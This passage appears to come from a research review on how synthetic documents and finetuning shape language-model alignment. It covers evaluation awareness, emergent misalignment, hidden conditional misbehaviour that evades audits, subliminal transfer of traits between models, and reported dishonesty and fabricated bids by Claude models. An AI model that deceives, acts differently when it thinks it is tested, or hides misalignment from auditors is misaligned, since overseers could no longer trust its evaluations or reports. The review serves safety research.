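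The model still used the new styles on other questions, to varying degrees, but gave harmful answers less often. In a reinforcement learning version, the reward combined dangerous advice with obedience to formatting instructions, and the skill at following instructions also carried over. Documents can therefore influence which parts of a dataset a model generalizes from, at least when the useful part is a style or skill the model already largely has.

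The model sometimes showed its special-mode behavior outside that mode. The researchers tested this with prompts that told the model it was in "simulation mode" or something similar, without using the invented word.

| Mode named in the prompt | Misbehaviour on broad tests |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Sandbox | 27% |
| Simulation | 33% |
| Quarantine | 37% |

Before the harmful finetuning, all of these prompts gave a rate of about 2%. An auditor who tested only with the default prompt would have seen the lowest figure in the table. The reinforcement learning version had a similar weakness. Adding formatting instructions to a question made harmful answers more likely, presumably because such instructions and harmful answers had appeared together in training.

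More documents did not always help. Misbehaviour on the broad tests was lowest (19%) with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 26% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with enough repetition the model learns the descriptions of bad conduct more readily than the condition attached to them. In Kutasov and colleagues' work, the blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, but their documents describe good conduct and have no such condition for the model to miss.

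The researchers also wrote corpora with harmless content, including one in which the special mode makes the AI relate every question to baking. These corpora lowered misbehaviour on the broad tests by about 13 points on average, compared with about 20 points for the corpora about unsafe conduct. Much of the protection therefore came from the idea of a separate mode rather than from any discussion of safety. But the harmless corpora did not protect the model under reinforcement learning, so the content mattered more there.

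A much simpler method worked about as well as the documents, or better, in most comparisons. During the harmful finetuning, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to give dangerous advice, then left it out afterwards. A developer would need another reason to train on 300 million tokens of documents instead of adding a few sentences to the prompt.

### Why Anthropic's results differ

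Kutasov and colleagues reported that their documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. Their study differs from the two less favourable ones in several ways at once.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI | Baines and colleagues, shipping task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Many styles of text about a constitution, plus stories | Scenarios in which an AI chooses well or badly | Workplace texts about rules for assigning crews |
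| Amount | Up to 350 million tokens | 340 million tokens | 1 million to 1 billion tokens |
| Later training | General chats; in one experiment, reinforcement learning that targets harmful conduct | Reasoning training with no safety content | General chats, then examples that fit or contradict the documents |
| Comparison | No documents | No documents; misaligned documents | Unrelated text; documents with the opposite motive |
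| Tests | Staged temptations, questions about values, an automated audit | Multiple choice, chat and agentic tasks | New runs on which the rules and profit disagree |

The two companies used nearly the same amount of text, so the amount cannot explain their disagreement. The content may explain part of it. Kutasov and colleagues mixed many kinds of document and gave reasons for good conduct, while every document in OpenAI's corpus has the same basic plot. OpenAI's researchers suggest trying documents that convey a model's specification or show the model reasoning about the rules.

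Differences in later training are at least as plausible an explanation. At Anthropic, later training rewarded the conduct that the documents describe, and their effect lasted. At OpenAI, it was neutral, and the effect faded on all but the closest tests. In the shipping task, a small part of it went against that conduct, and the effect nearly vanished. This pattern suggests that documents mainly reinforce what later training already teaches. But the three studies differ in many other ways, and in the Qwen results the documents gave real protection against a small amount of contrary data.

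Training on aligned documents gave the best results in OpenAI's blackmail test, so both companies found an effect in the same direction in the one scenario they both used. But training on misaligned documents also improved results there, so some of Anthropic's improvement may not depend on the conduct its documents describe.

Model size and each company's methods may matter too. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models and warn that other developers may get different results. Baines and colleagues followed published methods and expect that large companies have better ones. The clearest way to settle the matter would be to put one corpus through both kinds of later training and run both companies' tests on the resulting models.

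### Models that recognise a test

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption may fail if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Training on documents about AI safety could increase this ability, because many of them describe an AI that faces a temptation while under observation, as in a honeypot evaluation. For example, one sample from the misaligned corpus that OpenAI used is a news feature about "a controlled study of AI safety" in which an AI reviews another AI's code and stays silent about a flaw. A model trained on thousands of such documents might learn what a test looks like and behave well only when it recognises one.

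This is an alternative explanation for any improvement on such tests, and OpenAI's researchers say future work should control for it. It could explain why both of their corpora improved scores on blackmail and the dilemmas, since the two corpora describe the same kinds of situation. Both tests use invented scenarios, and scores did not improve as much on the test built from real ChatGPT conversations, which should look less like a test. However, scores on several other artificial tests did not improve much either, so the pattern is only weak support for this explanation.

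The salience hypothesis makes a different prediction about situations the model believes are real. The benefit should still appear in those situations if the documents help the model learn good habits, but disappear if the documents only help it spot tests.

Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. They could still have suspected that the situation was staged. Claude's constitution asks the model to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Documents that teach this could make test results more trustworthy even if the model recognises the tests.

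Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An essay by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a narrower figure from Anthropic's report on the model. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. The figure for three other recent Claude models was between 32% and 36%.

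Neither figure shows that synthetic documents caused the awareness, which could come from real writing about AI safety or from the tests themselves. The figures also don't show whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect.

A developer could separate the two explanations by running the control comparison twice, once on obviously staged scenarios and once on scenarios that the model takes to be real. If B is the rate of misbehaviour, the quantity of interest is

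[B(control) − B(documents)] on staged scenarios − [B(control) − B(documents)] on realistic ones

A value near zero would mean the documents help equally in both settings. A large positive value would mean much of the improvement appears only when the situation looks like a test. It is hard to find scenarios that a current model takes to be real. A model often mentions its suspicions in its written reasoning, which can help identify such scenarios, but this evidence may be getting less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let developers monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

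## Unintended generalization in experiments and released models

Training text can change behaviour that its writers never considered. In a mild example, Hu and colleagues' documents against reward hacking also made a model reason about reward more often. The best-studied cases come from chat data, where training on a narrow set of odd answers changes how a model behaves on unrelated subjects.

### Insecure code

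In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned models on chats in which a user asks for help with a simple coding task and the assistant writes code with security flaws. The models' answers to questions about other things then included wishes to harm humans or take over the world. The researchers found this by accident and named it emergent misalignment.

The most informative control in the insecure-code experiment kept the code but changed the request so that the user asked for flaws. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah recount in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). The assistant writes the same code in both versions, so the flaws alone cannot explain the misalignment. An auditor who read only the assistant's side of the data could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

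This is the basis of inoculation prompting, the simple method O'Brien and colleagues compared with their documents. The training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, but this can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on answers that game a stated scoring criterion, always with a system prompt asking for this. At its worst point in training, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before finetuning.

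The researchers then made these examples only a fifth of the training data and filled the rest with the model's own ordinary answers under a standard prompt. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7% under the special prompt, compared with 4.5% under the standard prompt and 9.5% under a new prompt that resembled the special one. As with O'Brien and colleagues' special mode, tests with the standard prompt alone would have missed the higher rates.

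### How much the effect varies

Emergent misalignment is often weaker than the most striking examples suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) finetuned Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice, and only 4.5% of its answers to Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions were misaligned. With so few questions, a result can depend heavily on how a model handles one or two of them.

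Small properties of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples could reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this turned out to be largely an effect of response length. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Differences in the training procedure seem to matter less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rose as the model fitted its training data more closely, and that changing the learning schedule made little difference. The gaps between runs shrank with more test questions, so some of the apparent variation may come from small tests.

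Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern in how far bad behaviour spreads. They finetuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic advice about one subject, such as medicine, and then asked about others, such as home repairs. If p_in is the rate of bad advice on the training subject and p_out the rate on another subject, the two approximately follow

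Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1). The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Suppose that α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time, and at 84% for medicine the figure for repairs would be 50%.

For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models well, with an r² of at least 0.9. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median r² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo 3 7B was a clear exception on one pair, with a β of 0.16, while the other models' values were between 0.39 and 0.66.

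Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) mostly moved a model along the line. These changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening what the model learned about its training subject. Training only the last three layers worked better. For medical advice and home repairs, β was 0.37 when the researchers trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three. But sycophancy spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained.

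A developer could use such a line to estimate behaviour on subjects that are expensive to test. However, the training data here openly showed the bad behaviour, and every test was a request for advice, so this is a much smaller generalization than going from insecure code to world domination.

### Old bird names

Finetuning can have side effects that don't involve anything harmful. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported finetuning GPT-4.1 on short chats in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant names one. The answers were 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century on other topics too, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. A reviewer might notice that the names were old, but no single answer would be worrying. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side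 Effects* (2026) includes a similar nineteenth-century character among the behaviours it targets.

Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in open models. Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, and found that the result depended on what else was in the training data. They put the same user's name before every request that the assistant answered with an old bird name. In some runs, they added requests from other users, which the assistant answered with bird names from the same book that are still used today. An LLM judge checked answers to ten general questions for a nineteenth-century character.

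| Training data | Nineteenth-century answers to the first user |
|---|---|
| 600 examples with old names | at most 10% |
| The same 600 and 20,000 with current names | 72% (Qwen), 77% (Gemma) |
| 5,000 examples, all with old names | at most 5% |

The models rarely answered other users this way. Adding general instruction data instead of current bird names had no effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example contains both a request for a bird and the first user's name, the model can attribute the old-fashioned answers to the request, and the change then stays out of other conversations. The added examples contain the same request without the old names, which rules out that attribution. In their explanation, the model therefore attributes the old-fashioned answers to the user's name, which can appear in any conversation.

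The judge was lenient, so the exact rates may be too high, and the models were small. The bird names came straight from the book, so the answers could not have carried over another model's habits. The same 600 examples had little effect in one dataset and a large effect in another. This matters for an audit because a developer who trains a model on a new corpus alone may wrongly conclude that the corpus is harmless. A control run on the full training mix avoids this problem.

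### A new character or ordinary learning

Marks and colleagues explain both the insecure code and the bird names by what they call persona selection. In their account, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each further training example is then evidence about what the assistant is like. In the notation of probability,

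P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character)

An invented example shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious and 99% to its being competent and honest. A malicious assistant would insert a flaw in its code half the time, and an honest one would introduce one by mistake 1% of the time. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice rises to 34%, and after two it is 96%. If the user asks for the flaw, either assistant would supply it, so the probability of malice stays at 1%. Finetuning does not literally apply this calculation, but the example shows why the wording of the request could matter so much.

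The same reasoning applies to the bird names. Someone who uses an obsolete name for a hawk is more likely than most people to live in the nineteenth century, and someone living then would also say that the United States has fewer states than it does today.

Marks and colleagues cite some evidence for this account from work on GPT-4o, which found an internal feature that becomes more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening or suppressing this feature changes how much the model misbehaves, and in pretraining text the feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues are still unsure how completely persona selection explains an assistant's behaviour.

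Li, Dai and colleagues object to treating emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil character. They argue that it is ordinary generalization, which weakens as a prompt becomes less like the training data. To measure this, they ran prompts through a model before finetuning and computed

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x in a middle layer and μ is the average of those lists over the training prompts. They then finetuned the model on harmful data and scored its answers to 822 real user prompts, all of which a model could answer in a harmful way.

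Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers became less harmful as distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Distance had almost no relation to the harmfulness of the original models' answers (−0.07). The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance would predict the answer to any single prompt less well.

Misalignment depended on the format of the training data as well as its subject. The same content caused much less misalignment when presented as code than as advice, and changing the format cut the rate by 52.5% on average. The researchers also tested an earlier claim that different harmful datasets push a model's activations in one shared direction. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained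 on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

For comparison, Li, Dai and colleagues told four ordinary models to act evil. Distance from the insecure-code data had no consistent relation to how harmful these models' answers were. The correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. For models finetuned on the insecure code, all four correlations were strongly negative.

This is good evidence that finetuning does not install the same evil character everywhere, but weaker evidence against persona selection, since a character may show more strongly in some settings than in others. Distance can indicate where a side effect will appear, but not what it will be. The formula does not explain why training on old bird names makes a model act as if it were in the nineteenth century rather than giving it an interest in birds.

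Adding a random token to the end of a prompt, or rephrasing the prompt, could change how harmful the answer was, and distance did not reliably predict these changes. A more detailed measure predicted them moderately well, but Li, Dai and colleagues had to fit it to answers from the finetuned model, so a developer could not use it before training.

### What each explanation predicts for documents about a virtuous AI

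If persona selection is right, stories about an admirable AI should improve an assistant's conduct even in situations the stories never mention. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend such stories, and expect them to be most needed for traits that fiction rarely gives to AIs, such as comfort with being switched off.

Their account also suggests that training on documents that look harmless can have bad effects. Suppose that a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The assistant could decline to reveal them or claim not to know them, but the second response is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the assistant more willing to lie in general. They also worry that a model trained to deny having emotions might infer that the assistant is hiding them. A reviewer should therefore consider both whether the action in a document is acceptable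 and what sort of AI would act that way.

Li, Dai and colleagues trained only on harmful chats, so applying their account to good documents is an extrapolation. The extrapolation suggests that the benefit would be largest on prompts that resemble the documents and would shrink as prompts become less similar. A corpus of articles and stories might then have little effect on an assistant running a company's accounts, because both the format and the situation differ.

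The evidence on documents is mixed. In OpenAI's experiment, the aligned copy's advantage over the misaligned one shrank as the tests became less like the documents, which fits the data explanation. Kutasov and colleagues' stories reduced blackmail without describing it, which fits persona selection more naturally, unless the story-like test scenario resembled the stories more than it appears to.

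A developer could test this by measuring, before training, how far each test prompt is from the corpus, then checking after training whether the improvement over the control run shrinks with distance. If it does, good results on nearby prompts would be weak evidence of good results on distant ones. An improvement that stayed the same at every distance would suggest that training had changed the model's character.

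### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

The clearest recent case in a released model came from training on tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

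The explanation appears in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a test from Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers can be adversarial, deliveries can fail and customers can demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs had seen concerning behavior from earlier Claude models in this test but found no clear instances of it in Opus 4.8.

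Anthropic says that it monitors how different training environments affect alignment, but it does not say how it identified this one or how much dishonesty the training caused. It states confidently that the training "contributed" to the dishonesty, which leaves room for other causes. When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. How much of that improvement came from dropping the business training is unknown, and comparing the two models cannot settle it because they also differ in other ways.

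Dropping the training made Opus 4.8 earn less in the simulation, because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. It was also somewhat easier to manipulate through prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads during a task), although Anthropic says its safeguards closed this gap in practice. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi strongly suspects that the missing practice against adversarial agents also caused the weakness to prompt injection, but Anthropic does not make that connection.

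Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business ability without the dishonesty. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, set a record on Vending-Bench with an average final balance of $11,182, but fabricated supplier bids. The model may have lied because the simulation rewards profit, so the fabrication does not show that the old training had returned.

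Persona selection may explain the Opus 4.7 case, because hard bargaining against deceptive opponents may be more typical of a dishonest character than of an honest one. If the training rewarded successful deception, that would explain the case just as well. An outsider cannot check which explanation is right without seeing the training tasks.

### Accidental patterns in post-training data

Side effects can also come from combining datasets that each serve a sensible purpose. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in commercial models and in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of its training data.

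One of Tülu 3's training datasets teaches the model to disagree with users who are wrong. About 250 of its examples correct false premises in questions about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected true claims in the same form. It denied, for example, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had apparently learned to disagree with this type of question instead of checking whether the claim was true.

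Murray and colleagues looked for such failures with a program that writes prompts with different combinations of features and keeps trying prompts similar to the ones that produce bad answers. To look for a cause, they searched the training data for similar answers and counted which features the prompts for those answers had in common.

| Behaviour of Tülu 3 | Pattern in the training data | Evidence for the cause |
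|---|---|---|
| Denies true claims about inventions | About 250 corrections of false claims in the same form | Retraining on changed data |
| Writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal language | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | A match between data and behaviour |
| Says that its own developer made other companies' models | 220 prompts about who made Tülu 3 | A match between data and behaviour |
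| Invents the output of a maths tool it does not have | One maths dataset often combines LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with use of the tool | Adding LaTeX to other questions raised use of the tool by 50% |
| Skips its reasoning on logic questions | Short answers in data-extraction tasks with a particular layout | Adding the layout cut accuracy by 14%, but hardly affected another model |

The invention case has the strongest evidence because Murray and colleagues changed the training data and trained new models. Removing the false claims reduced the wrong denials, and so did adding true claims with correct answers. Removing the rest of the disagreement dataset also lowered the rate, so the 250 examples were not the only cause. For the tool and the logic questions, the researchers changed the test prompts but not the training data. Those tests show what triggers the behaviour, but only suggest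 that it likely came from the training data.

Murray and colleagues found similar failures in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 but did not trace them to training data. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. In a search for such unjustified contradictions, 52% of the final prompts produced one from Haiku 4.5 and 9% produced one from Claude Opus 4.5. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because the search program selected prompts that caused failures. But most of the failures persisted after small changes in wording.

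Marks and colleagues discuss almost the same mistake by Haiku 4.5. They think the model may be trying to play a knowledgeable assistant that also says no to simple sums, perhaps because it expects a trick. The Tülu 3 results suggest the simpler possibility that some of Haiku's training data paired this form of question with a correction, which only Anthropic could check.

The cases Murray and colleagues traced all involve chat examples, but a corpus of documents could contain the same kind of accidental pattern. Suppose that in every newsletter about AI bookkeepers, the assistant checks its work, finds a mistake and reports it. A model trained on these newsletters might learn to be honest about its mistakes, or it might learn that every check should end with a reported error, and report errors it had not made. The invention experiment suggests preventing this by including newsletters in which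 the assistant checks its work and finds nothing wrong.

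## Traits passed on by the model that wrote the documents

A trained model can also pick up traits from the model that wrote its documents. Researchers call the writing model the teacher and the trained model the student. Some of the teacher's traits are visible in the text, such as an opinion, a factual error or a frequently repeated phrase. Others can reach the student even though no document mentions them.

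### Traits a reader could find

Suppose a developer asks a teacher model for a thousand newsletters about honest AI bookkeepers. The teacher might attribute most errors to a human clerk, misstate the same tax rule every time, and end each story with a grateful client. A student model trained on these newsletters may learn to report its own mistakes, but it may also learn to distrust clerks and misstate the tax rule.

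Developers already look for such habits. Kutasov and colleagues ban certain names, and Google DeepMind removed chats that opened with validation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's comparison of three teachers suggests that the choice of teacher matters, but it does not separate the effect of a teacher's opinions from that of its style or writing skill.

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a single stylistic habit, writing in French. They trained student models on French worked solutions to school maths problems. The models improved at maths, but ordinary finetuning also made them more likely to answer English questions in French.

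A reviewer can find habits like these by counting names, phrases and plot endings, but opinions are harder to catch. An LLM judge from the teacher's family might share the teacher's opinions and not flag them. Comparing the documents with another writer's documents on the same topics should reveal more than a judge's score would.

### Traits the text never mentions

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait by training on text the teacher wrote, even when the text is unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the main experiment. Cloud and colleagues told the teacher in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answers that referred to the trait and finetuned the student, a second copy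 of the same model, on the rest without the prompt. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step maths reasoning, though its strength varied from animal to animal. Teachers could pass on harmful traits too. Cloud and colleagues finetuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned, had it write numbers, and removed those with bad associations, but the student still became misaligned. Filters that examine the text can therefore miss such signals.

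Traits mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. For example, a Qwen student learned almost nothing from numbers generated by a GPT-4o teacher. Models also could not name the hidden trait when they read hundreds or thousands of the examples in a prompt instead of being trained on them.

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose because it is closer to synthetic documents than number lists are. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 plain sentences on subjects such as microscopes. GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love a particular animal, paraphrased them, and an LLM judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The researchers then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. As a control, they trained another copy on paraphrases from the same model without the prompt.

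Compared with this control, the student's preference rose by 19 points for dolphins, 11 for eagles, and only 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. If the same holds for character traits, a dishonest teacher could pass on some of its dishonesty in documents that praise honesty. But Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences and did not have humans check the paraphrases.

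### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the teacher and the student need to be related. For a model with a single output, the argument has four steps.

1. Teacher and student start with identical parameters. Training then gives the teacher its trait by a small change to those parameters, Δ.
2. Take any input, however unrelated to the trait. Let g list how much the output rises for each unit increase in each parameter. The teacher's output on this input has then shifted by about g · Δ.
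3. The student takes a small gradient step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. With a step size of η, its parameters change by η (g · Δ) g.
4. The dot product of the teacher's change and the student's change measures how far they agree. It equals η (g · Δ)², and a square cannot be negative.

To first order, the student's training step moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change, or has no effect in that direction if the change does not affect the teacher's output on the training input.

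Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters, and the teacher's training raised the first by 1 and the second by 2. On some unrelated input, the output rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and falls by 1 per unit of the second, so the teacher's output is now higher by 3 − 2 = 1. To match it, the student raises its first parameter by 3 for every 1 it lowers the second. The second parameter moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overall agreement between the two changes is (1 × 3) + (2 × −1) = 1, which is still positive.

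If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, its g also differs. The product in step 4 is then no longer a square and can be negative.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the idea with small image classifiers, a setting that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses in detail. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and also had extra outputs that nobody trained. The student learned only to copy those extra outputs on unrelated images, such as random noise, but still gained some ability to recognise digits.

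The theorem covers one small step close to the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem gives no guarantee for a long training run once the teacher has moved far away. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) makes a similar point about the student, whose gradients change as it trains. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect, so a positive effect could be too small to notice.

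### Whether the student learns a single direction

Researchers disagree about what the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it mostly learns one steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They repeated the number experiment with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, and compared a direction in the teacher with one in the student. The teacher's direction is the average change in its activations when it is given a prompt such as "You love cats", and the student's is the average change in its activations after finetuning. During training, the student's direction came to align closely with the teacher's.

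They then tested whether each direction is sufficient for the effect and whether it is necessary.

| Intervention | Tests whether the direction is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the student's direction to the original model | Sufficient | The model names the animal significantly more often |
| Reset the student along its direction to the original model's values | Necessary | More than half of the acquired behaviour disappears |
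| Add the teacher's direction, with no prompt, while the model writes numbers | Sufficient | Students acquire the preference |
| Remove the teacher's direction while the prompted teacher writes numbers | Necessary | Students acquire almost nothing |

This suggests how meaningless numbers can transmit a trait. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also shifts the teacher's choice of numbers in arbitrary ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but not the shifts in the numbers. The student learns the vector because it helps to predict the numbers, and so also acquires a liking for cats. Another model's cat vector would shift its numbers differently, which would explain why transfer between models fails.

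The account also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen, adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make the original model favour those animals, and students did not learn to favour them either. But the student's direction did not explain the whole effect in Qwen, and Blank and colleagues do not claim that it fully explains subliminal learning.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the account held for only some teachers. When they gave the teacher its preference for an animal by adding a vector, the student learned that vector. When they used a prompt instead, the student acquired the preference about as well or better, but its activations hardly matched the animal's vector.

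The two studies defined the vector differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the trait prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used the model's response to requests such as "Tell me about cats". But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a new vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, and it still failed to transfer the preference, even though it could have taken any direction.

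Both studies support the idea that arbitrary features of a particular model carry the signal. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the parameters that teacher and student shared, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. If meaningful links between animals and numbers carried the signal, the noise should have weakened transfer.

### Whether it happens only with small add-ons

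Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes a model's original weights W₀ and trains a small add-on:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r sets the size of the narrow matrices B and A, which limits how complex a change the add-on can make, and α scales that change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights. If this held generally, a developer who trains every parameter would have little reason to worry about such transfer.

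*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, shows that the earlier finding does not hold in general. The earlier comparisons used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. With the learning rate tuned, low-rank adapters transferred the trait from 10,000 examples. High-rank adapters and full training needed far more data, and with up to a million examples full training approached the level of the adapters. The examples had to be distinct, since forty passes over 10,000 examples worked less well than two passes over 25,800.

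Nief and colleagues also found that, regardless of rank, transfer was much stronger when the test prompt matched the training prompt. At rank 32, a Qwen student of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% with no system prompt. Even when training used no system prompt, the effect disappeared if the researchers trained and tested without the markers that separate turns in a chat.

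Text can also carry a trait that a student trained on it does not pick up. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that would make the numbers a teacher model had generated most likely. In theory, no prompt fits the data better than the one that produced it. Of the 20 prompts they recovered, 18 named the teacher's favorite animal. The method sometimes worked on data from which a student had not picked up the trait, and some of those students acquired it when their training was changed.

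### Whether unrelated models are safe

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account, which does not require a shared starting point. They start from an approximate regularity in the probabilities that language models assign:

log p(response | system prompt, request) ≈ φ(system prompt) · ψ(request, response)

Here φ and ψ turn text into lists of roughly 10,000 numbers. The system prompt "You really love owls" corresponds to the direction φ(owls) − φ(no prompt). Almost any training example, even one unrelated to owls, points slightly along or against this direction. Training on many examples that point along it shifts the model as the prompt would.

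Small leanings add up quickly across many examples. Suppose an owl-loving model is 1% more likely than an ordinary one to write each of 10,000 examples. No single example would reveal which model wrote it, but the owl-loving model would be 1.01^10,000 (more than 10⁴³) times more likely to write the whole set.

To test the account, Aden-Ali and colleagues selected examples from existing preference data, which pairs each request with a better and a worse answer. Depending on the selection, models trained on the examples favoured an animal, took on the persona of an evil ruler or replied in a language absent from the data. The same selections also worked on models from other families. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain this by assuming that ψ is similar across models. They suggest that such data bring out tendencies the model already has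 rather than add new information.

This is consistent with the failures Cloud and colleagues saw between different models. Varied examples deliberately selected for a trait may be associated with it in many models, while a list of numbers may be associated with it in only one. Synthetic documents are closer to the varied examples in content, but nobody normally selects them for a hidden trait.

### Traits close to the teacher's own

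A student may also end up with a slightly different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a study from October, used lists of 30 colours, cities or animals. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, they measured

gain(z, z′) = average of log [p(z′) after training / p(z′) before training]

over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" In one case, a teacher that liked emerald raised the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald".

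Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of 900 comparisons. If gains were random, this would happen about 97% of the time with 30 candidate traits, so the teacher's own trait did have an advantage. In all 30 experimental settings, gains were larger within groups of traits, such as shades of one hue, than between groups, which is better evidence of a pull towards related traits. An auditor who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss a closely related one.

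### When a developer's model writes for its successor

Developers often use their own models to write training documents, as Anthropic does with Claude. The experiments match this situation in some respects.

| Condition | In most of the experiments | When a model writes for its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Teacher and student are copies of one model | Shared only if both descend from the same base model |
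| Teacher's trait | One strong preference, usually from a prompt | Many dispositions from long post-training |
| Text | Short answers in a chat format | Long documents with no chat turns |
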